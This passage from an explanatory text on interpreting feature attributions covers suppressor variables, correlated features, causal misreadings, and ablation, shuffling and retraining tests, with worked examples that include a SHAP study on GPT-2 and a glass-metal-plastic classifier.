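Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond by giving up completeness and keeping linearity. They define relevances for simple functions, which are 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and add these to get the relevances for other models. In one version, a feature's relevance is the average output when that feature keeps its actual value and the others vary evenly over their ranges. This is easy to interpret, but features the model doesn't use can now get nonzero relevance. If the output is just x₁ and both features range from 0 to 1, x₂ gets a relevance of 0.5 for every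 instance. As with a complete method, the relevances also describe the level of the output, so they don't show whether a small change in a feature would raise or lower it.

### Relevance for a feature that carries no information about the class

Even if a model responds to a feature, that feature may not be associated with the class. For example, a suppressor variable isn't informative on its own, but it improves predictions by helping the model remove noise from another feature.

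Suppose the class is +1 or −1 and the noise is independently +1 or −1. The first feature is the class plus the noise, and the second is the noise alone. The best score is x₁ − x₂, because the noise cancels and only the class remains. With the averages of both features, which are zero, as the baseline, the four equally common cases are:

| Class | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ | Score |
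|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 | −1 |

The second feature has the same values in both classes, so it can't predict the class better than chance. But in half of the cases it receives all the relevance. Both features have a mean absolute relevance of 1, so a bar chart would show them as equally important.

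Averaging the relevances towards the true class would distinguish the two features, giving +1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. For a linear score with the mean as the baseline, this average is the feature's coefficient times its covariance with the class, so it is zero for any feature uncorrelated with the class. But the model still needs x₂, because without it the best possible classifier has to guess whenever x₁ is 0 and is right in only 75% of cases.

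Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, regard suppressors as a fundamental problem for feature attribution. By their definition, a method has the statistical association property if it gives a feature significant relevance only when the feature is associated with the true class. According to their review of earlier proofs, gradients, LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all lack this property, as do counterfactual explanations, which look for changes to an instance that would alter its prediction.

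Ignoring features with low relevance doesn't solve the problem, as *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out, because a suppressor can rank near the top. In one of Haufe and colleagues' examples, only the first feature depends on the class, but the noise in the two features is correlated. The best linear classifier gives them weights in the ratio

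1 : −c · s₁/s₂

where c is the correlation of the noise and s₁ and s₂ are its standard deviations. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is slightly larger than that of the informative feature. If the first feature is much noisier than the second, the ratio can be as large as one likes.

Suppressors are plausible in real data. Haufe and colleagues imagine a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model would use age to correct the blood pressure reading. A doctor who saw high relevance for age might conclude that older people are more at risk, or dismiss the model because age is known not to affect the disease.

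Nobody knows how common such cases are. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says their practical effect is hard to estimate and likely varies between fields, and recommends simulations with realistic data for each application. It also notes that suppressors depend on the class once the other features are known. In the table, if x₁ is 0, x₂ reveals the class exactly. A claim that a feature is associated with the class therefore needs to specify whether the feature is considered alone or together with others.

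#### Is the attribution wrong?

One can reply that the attribution correctly describes the model, because the score x₁ − x₂ does use x₂. In the second row of the table, changing x₂ from −1 to +1 while x₁ stays at 0 changes the score from +1 to −1 and reverses the predicted class. Giving x₂ a relevance of zero would have hidden its effect on the prediction.

Haufe and colleagues accept that most attribution methods are meant only to find the features a model uses, but they question what "use" means in such a case. If the noise changed, x₁ and x₂ would change together and the score would stay the same. The model's output is statistically independent of x₂, although x₂ appears in its formula. So whether x₂ influences the output depends on whether one edits only its entry in the data or changes what that entry measures.

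An auditor checking a model for discrimination needs to know what a feature does in the model, and the size of its relevance doesn't show that. Suppose an aptitude test underrates women by five points and a hiring model adds the five points back. Sex would have some relevance in every prediction, but removing it from the model would make the outcome less fair.

Haufe and colleagues go further and argue that an attribution method needs the statistical association property for all the usual purposes, including checking models for faults. That seems too strong, because the model uses x₂ to cancel noise, and its predictions get worse if the sensor that measures x₂ breaks. An engineer who wants to know which sensors the model depends on needs a method that gives x₂ high relevance.

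For questions about the data, comparing the classes directly is more useful. An analyst can plot x₂ separately for each class and see that the distributions are the same. The Pattern method, which Haufe and colleagues recommend, relates each feature separately to the output of a linear model and correctly assigns x₂ a score of zero. Newer versions also handle nonlinear models and single predictions.

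### Association without relevance

A feature with little relevance can still be related to the class. If two features carry almost the same information, a model can use only one of them, and which one it uses may depend on chance events in training.

Caraker and colleagues give the example of a credit model that uses annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated in lending data. Over 20 training runs that differ only in their random starting point, SHAP can rank income first in about half of them and the debt ratio first in the rest. The lender's official reason for refusing an applicant would then depend on that starting point.

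Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of such features can have three properties at once: it follows the model, stays the same after retraining, and puts every pair of features in order. Suppose one trained model relies more on income and another, equally good, relies more on the debt ratio. A ranking that follows the model has to change between the two, so a ranking that stays the same has to be wrong about one of them. Declaring a tie is the only way to avoid both problems, but it leaves the pair unordered. Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked mathematics.

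How unevenly relevance is split between two correlated features depends on the type of model. In an idealised account of gradient boosting, which builds a model from a sequence of decision trees, the feature that the first tree happens to choose receives 1/(1 − ρ²) times the relevance of the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.8, it receives about 2.8 times as much. In the lasso, a linear model that sets some coefficients to zero, one feature can receive all the relevance and the other none. In random forests, which train their trees independently, the difference shrinks as the number of trees grows.

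Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. They recommend averaging the mean absolute SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which reduced ranking reversals to below 1%. Equally useful features then receive approximately equal scores. The average better indicates which features are useful for the task, but it does not describe the one model that a lender uses.

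Another option is to score correlated features as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attributions fail, even for very simple functions, and proves a positive result for grouped attributions. The lender could more easily defend a combined relevance for income and the debt ratio than a ranking of the two.

### Relevance and causes

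A feature can have high relevance and a strong association with the class without causing it. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a genetic condition that affects behaviour. A model can use the behaviour to predict the condition, and changing the behaviour would change the prediction but not the patient's genes. A recommendation based on the model's relevances would therefore treat a symptom without changing the disease.

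SHAP's terminology can encourage this mistake. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* calls the marginal version "interventional" and writes it with the do-operator, the standard symbol for an intervention in causal analysis. This intervention is on the model's inputs, and the definition assumes that setting some of them leaves the others unchanged. In reality, a higher income might also reduce the number of missed payments. Sarpong and Commey write that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose that are rarely stated and even more rarely true.

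Toxicologists face the same problem when a model predicts whether a chemical is harmful. *A review on advances in chemical compound toxicology prediction* advises them to treat a high SHAP value for part of a molecule as a hypothesis and look for independent biological evidence, such as experiments, before concluding that this part causes the harm. The review adds that the values can change with how the software represents the molecule.

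Advising individuals how to change a model's decision requires even more knowledge. Haufe and colleagues cite Karimi and others, who showed that reliable recommendations generally require a complete causal model of how the features affect each other. Observational data can't provide one, so a lender's test set, however large, can't show by itself what would happen to Cleo's other features, or to the risk of default, if Cleo earned more. Karimi and colleagues therefore developed methods that work with partial causal knowledge.

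## Checking a reading by changing the input

A test set is enough to test claims about the model, but it can't settle claims about causes in the world. An analyst can change a feature, run the model again and see whether the output changes as expected from the plot. The usual ways are to replace the feature's value in one instance, shuffle its values across the test set, or train a new model without the feature. Each test measures something different, so the results for the same feature can differ widely.

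### Replacing a value

Ablation replaces a feature's value in one instance with a reference value. If Cleo had missed two payments, the average, instead of five, the logit would fall from 2.5 to −0.2. This drop of 2.7 equals the relevance of missed payments measured from the average, as it always does in a linear model.

In a nonlinear model, a feature's relevance can differ greatly from the change in output when that feature is replaced. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated Gradients assigns zero to both features because their effects cancel along the straight line from the baseline to the point. Yet replacing either feature with 0 raises the output from 0 to 1. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes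 a similar problem in images, where attributions in a signed map can cancel for pixels that the model responds to and that deletion tests still detect.

A single pixel rarely changes the output of an image classifier, so researchers delete many pixels in order of relevance and record the probability of the class after each step. If the relevances are right, the probability should fall quickly when the most relevant parts go first and slowly when the least relevant go first. The degradation score measures the gap:

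DS = (1/m) · Σᵢ (probability after deleting the i least relevant parts − probability after deleting the i most relevant parts)

It runs from −1 to 1, and a score near zero means that the order makes no difference.

The probability can also fall because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. *Back to the Baseline* therefore says that a replacement value should both remove information and keep the image realistic. None of the common choices did both. For most of them, the network confidently classified even an image made up entirely of the replacement. Insertion tests start from such an image and add the most relevant pixels first. They rank attribution methods more consistently than deletion tests do, but 80% of the insertion score comes from images far outside the normal data.

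*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) repeats the test with a second replacement value, which is a sensible precaution. The paper also measures the Minimal Deletion Set, the smallest change that alters the predicted class. This measure suits claims about the decision better than claims about the score.

The replacement value can be evidence for a class. Replacing missed payments with zero always favours "no default", so it has a large effect on Cleo's prediction and none on Ana's. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, found such differences between classes in four data sets. For one network on the two-class data set FordA, replacing values with zero gave an average degradation score of 0.205. Subtracting half the difference between the two classes as a penalty lowered the score to −0.001, so one class must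 have averaged about 0.41 and the other about zero. Anyone who runs a deletion test should report the results separately for each class.

Deletion tests also don't show whether a map highlights the pattern that distinguishes the classes in the data. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), Baer and colleagues inserted a pattern at a known position in artificial series of 150 time steps. They compared the degradation score with a score for how well the relevances located the pattern. The two scores were only weakly correlated and often differed on which class had the better explanations. One possible reason is that a network can recognise a long pattern from a small part of it. A map that highlights only this part would describe the network correctly but miss most of the pattern.

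### Shuffling a column

To test a claim about the whole test set, an analyst can shuffle one feature's column and leave the others alone. The feature's importance is then

average loss after shuffling − average loss before shuffling

This test needs the true labels but no replacement value, because every value comes from the data. It directly measures how much worse the predictions become, unlike shuffling all columns before computing SHAP values.

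The shuffled rows, like the mixtures that SHAP evaluates, can be impossible. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished school before they were born. The model's errors on such rows reveal little about how it uses the feature for real people.

One solution is to shuffle only the part of the feature that the other features don't predict. The analyst predicts income from the other features, shuffles the prediction errors among the applicants, and adds them back to the predictions. Some of the new values can still fall outside the usual range, so Borgonovo and colleagues first convert every feature to a normal distribution and convert it back afterwards. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features depend on each other in the way that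 normally distributed variables do (a Gaussian copula). For another measure, they move each value only to the ends of a short interval around it and record how much the prediction changes.

Plain and restricted shuffling agree when features are independent. When features are correlated, plain shuffling can give them much higher scores than restricted shuffling does. *TRIP* (2025) argues that unrealistic rows inflate these scores. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) objects that restricted shuffling can greatly underestimate the importance of correlated features. It also points out that restricted shuffling estimates the same quantity as removing the feature and retraining the model, which explains much of the disagreement.

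### Training without the feature

The R package *xplainfi* (2026) includes this test as leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO). Like R-LOCO, it compares models trained with and without the feature, but over the whole data set. Neither model has to make predictions for unrealistic rows, but the test can take a lot of computation when there are many features.

LOCO measures whether the task needs the feature, while shuffling measures how much the existing model depends on it. Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, derived formulas for this difference in linear regression. A case with two features shows the effect. Suppose the outcome is x₁ + x₂ plus noise, both features have a variance of 1, and a linear model has learned the formula correctly. The table shows how much each test raises the mean squared error:

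| Correlation of x₁ and x₂ | Shuffle x₁ | Retrain without x₁ | Retrain without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.02 | 3.98 |

The coefficient of x₁ is 1 in every row, so shuffling always has the same effect. Retraining has less and less effect because the retrained model can use x₂ in place of x₁. Bladen and colleagues found that their formulas are also reasonable approximations for random forests.

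An analyst who looked only at the LOCO scores might discard both features in the last row, although together they carry all the information. *iLOCO* (2025) addresses this by also leaving out pairs of features. A lender's model may use both income and the ratio of debt to income even if the LOCO score for income is near zero. That score shows only that the lender could do without income.

#### Remove and retrain, or keep and retrain

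Researchers also use retraining to compare attribution methods. In the best-known version, ROAR, they remove the pixels that a method ranks as most relevant from every image, retrain the network, and measure how much accuracy drops. A good method should cause a large drop, but many popular methods have done no better than random deletion.

Cai and colleagues attribute this partly to the signs of the attributions. Removing pixels in order from the most positive to the most negative leaves the negative ones in the image until last. These often lie on the object, because it shares visual details with other classes, so the retrained network can learn to recognise the object from them.

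Cai and colleagues propose keeping the most relevant pixels instead of removing them. With 90% of the pixels gone, Integrated Gradients came first on all three small image collections, whereas under ROAR it had done worse than random deletion. For theoretical reasons, the researchers had expected Integrated Gradients to win, and they cite the result in support of the new test. The support is weak because nobody knows the true ranking of the methods. The new test did not always favour Integrated Gradients. On ImageNet, the gap in accuracy between keeping and removing the pixels the method ranked highest averaged 21.5 points for one network but only 3.3 for another.

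### Does the sign predict the direction?

Deletion tests mostly check whether relevances rank the features correctly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes two more direct ways to compare relevances with measured effects, by their correlation and by their average difference. Relevances of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with effects of 10, 20 and 30, but differ from them by 18 on average.

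Before checking the direction of a score, an analyst has to know what its sign means. Ana's missed payments have a negative relevance (−1.8) but a positive gradient (+0.9), and both correctly indicate that replacing her zero with the average of two will raise the logit. An ordinary deletion test would mark the gradient as wrong, because it counts a positive score as correct only if replacing the feature lowers the output.

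Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, correct this by taking account of both signs:

directed change = sign of the relevance × sign of the change in the feature × change in the output

For Ana's gradient, all three factors are positive, so the product correctly counts in the gradient's favour. The measure was tested on 4,744 explanations of models for skin lesions and home loans. In the linear models, the gradient gives the exact effect of small changes, yet it scored barely better than random numbers on the ordinary test. On the directed test, it scored clearly above the other methods.

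The directed measure suits only methods that describe small changes, such as gradients. Ana's relevance of −1.8 would fail it. In the linear loan model, a version of SHAP often scored below random numbers. The measure also works less well for images, because each step replaces many pixels at once and their changes can point in opposite directions.

*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) uses a different test for relevances measured from a baseline. The test starts from an input without information and reveals the features from the most positive relevance to the most negative, then repeats this in reverse order. If the signs are right, the output should be higher on average in the first run. The paper uses the test for models that predict a number, but it would work equally well for a logit.

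The size of the change also matters. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that the sign of the gradient in Integrated Gradients can depend on how strongly one perturbs the input. A test of a claim about one more missed payment should therefore add exactly one missed payment to the input.

### SHAP and measured effects in a language model

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compared single and averaged SHAP scores with the effects of direct changes. The study used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and positive and negative sentences from film reviews. It scored the model's internal features rather than words. These features were found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few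 of which are active at once. The autoencoder had 32,768 features for the seventh layer.

Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict a review's sentiment from these features. The linear probe was right for 76% of the validation sentences, and a neural network that used only 116 of the features was right for 74%. SHAP was then used to calculate each feature's relevance for the probe's logit.

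Each feature's real effect was measured by changing the feature inside GPT-2. Ablation set the feature's activity to zero, and steering added a fixed amount to it. The effect was the resulting change in the difference between two next-word logits, the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful".

#### One sentence or the average of many

For each of 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed took the 20 features with the largest relevance in that sentence and the 20 with the largest average relevance over 2,000 sentences. They ablated each feature and calculated rank correlations between the relevances and the effects of ablation. They ignored the signs of both when testing how well relevance predicts the size of an effect. When testing how well it predicts the direction, they kept the signs and arranged them so that a positive correlation always means a correct prediction.

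| Probe | Features compared | Size: instance-wise | Size: averaged | Direction: instance-wise | Direction: averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Linear | Active only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network | All | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Neural network | Active only | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

With all features included, the instance-wise scores look much better than the averages at predicting the size of the change. But many features with a high average are inactive in any given sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so the instance-wise scores benefit from reflecting which features are active. When only active features were compared, the instance-wise scores lost their advantage for the linear probe, where the remaining difference could be due to chance, and did worse than the averages for the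 neural network.

Among active features, instance-wise scores still predicted direction better than averaged ones in 88% of sentences for the linear probe and 92% for the neural network. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction.

This is true of the averages they used, but those averages were unlikely to predict direction. The relevances are signed, and the 2,000 sentences and the 100 background sentences are random samples of the same reviews, so positive and negative relevances largely cancel in the average. For the linear probe, only sampling error remains. The sign of each average is therefore largely due to chance, and all 100 sentences share the same signs. The averages still tend to be larger in magnitude for features with large coefficients and a wide spread, which may be why they predicted size reasonably well. The instance-wise correlations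 of 0.14 and 0.09 are also too weak to predict the direction of any particular effect with confidence.

Another result supports this explanation. When Xie and Al-Moubayed steered all 116 features at the last word, the direction of the effects had a correlation of 0.41 with the linear probe's coefficients and −0.05 with the averaged SHAP scores. The coefficients are not averages, so positive and negative values cannot cancel out in them.

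#### Agreement between methods

For the neural network, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a version of Gradient×Input ranked the features similarly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But they correlated only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the steering effects, and none predicted the direction. Methods can agree because they explain the same probe with similar formulas, so their agreement is not evidence that the features have the effects in GPT-2 implied by their attributions.

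Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the cause of each change. They added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to neutral sentences, or deleted the only emotional word from others, and checked whether SHAP identified the features whose activity had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions. GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the deleted words did matter. They suspect that a deletion changes many features, each too little to stand out.

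These results come from one small model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task, and most of the correlations are weak. In ten repetitions with random sets of 20 features, none of the correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests. SHAP was used to explain the probes, but the interventions changed GPT-2, so a relevance could be right about the probe and still fail to predict what happens in the language model. An analyst who explains a classifier's logit should therefore measure the effect of an intervention on that same logit.

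### A worked reading: glass, metal or plastic

Suppose a recycling plant uses a softmax classifier with two features: weight and clarity, which is how much light passes through an item. Both are measured from the average of nine test items, in arbitrary units. The logits are

glass = weight + clarity

metal = weight − clarity

plastic = 0

| Item | True class | Weight | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
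| Bottle | Glass | +5 | +2 |
| Jar | Glass | +4 | +3 |
| Vial | Glass | 0 | +4 |
| Pan | Metal | +6 | −3 |
| Tin | Metal | +4 | −2 |
| Can | Metal | +2 | −4 |
| Tub | Plastic | −6 | +1 |
| Cup | Plastic | −7 | +1 |
| Bag | Plastic | −8 | −2 |

The classifier gets all nine right, each with a probability of about 0.98 or more. With the average item as the baseline, the relevances for "glass" equal the feature values, so the table also contains the relevance maps.

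In the box plot of absolute relevances for "glass", weight has a median of 5 and a box from 4 to 6. Clarity has a median of 2 and a box from 2 to 3. The obvious reading is that weight strongly influences the class "glass", and more than clarity does.

It helps to split the relevance values by true class and sign. The median relevance of weight is +4 for glass items, +4 for metal items and −7 for plastic items. The medians for the clarity feature are +3, −3 and +1, respectively. Weight counts towards "glass" as much for metal items as for glass ones, so it may not help the classifier tell them apart.

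Both typical and outlying items are worth checking. The jar is typical of the glass items and the cup of the plastic ones, since each has its group's median relevance for both features. The vial is an outlier for weight, with a relevance of zero that appears as a separate point below the whisker in the original box plot.

**Read their maps contrastively.** Subtracting the relevances for a rival class gives:

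| Item | Contrast | Weight | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar | Glass against metal | 0 | +6 |
| Jar | Glass against plastic | +4 | +3 |
| Vial | Glass against metal | 0 | +8 |
| Vial | Glass against plastic | 0 | +4 |
| Cup | Plastic against glass | +7 | −1 |
| Cup | Plastic against metal | +7 | +1 |

For the jar, weight matters only in the comparison with plastic.

**Ablate the features in these items.** Replacing one feature at a time with its average changes the probability of the true class as follows:

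| Item | Original | Average weight | Average clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Vial | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Cup | 1.00 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Without the cup's unusual weight, the classifier labels it "glass". The jar's weight hardly affects its classification, but without the jar's clarity, the classifier can't distinguish it from metal.

**Test the whole set.** The next table shows the accuracy after shuffling one column, averaged over all possible orders:

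| Column shuffled | Glass | Metal | Plastic | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 67% | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Clarity | 56% | 44% | 100% | 67% |

Across all items, shuffling weight reduces the classifier's performance more than shuffling clarity, which agrees with the box plot. For the glass items alone, shuffling clarity has the larger effect. The box plot for "glass" does not show this because two thirds of its values come from items that are not glass.

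Shuffling also produces unrealistic items, such as a pan that weighs as little as a plastic bag. A more realistic test shuffles weight only among the six glass and metal items. All six predictions stay correct in every order, which confirms that the classifier doesn't need weight to tell glass from metal.

A linear classifier retrained on clarity alone could still get eight of the nine items right, because two of the plastic items have a clarity between those of the glass and metal items. The task therefore hardly requires weight, even though the existing classifier depends heavily on it.

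Weight ranks first in the box plot because the weights of most items move the "glass" logit a long way from its baseline. It has no relevance in the vial's map because the vial's weight is exactly average and so does not move the logit from its baseline. The classifier still uses the vial's weight. If the vial were as light as the tub, the classifier would call it plastic with a probability of 0.88.

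The sentence "weight strongly influences the class 'glass'" is too vague. The evidence supports a narrower claim: "On these nine items, this classifier relies on weight to separate plastic from glass and metal, and on clarity to separate glass from metal." This claim is about the classifier's scores and predicted classes. To claim that weight is associated with the material, the plant would have to compare the weights of many more items.
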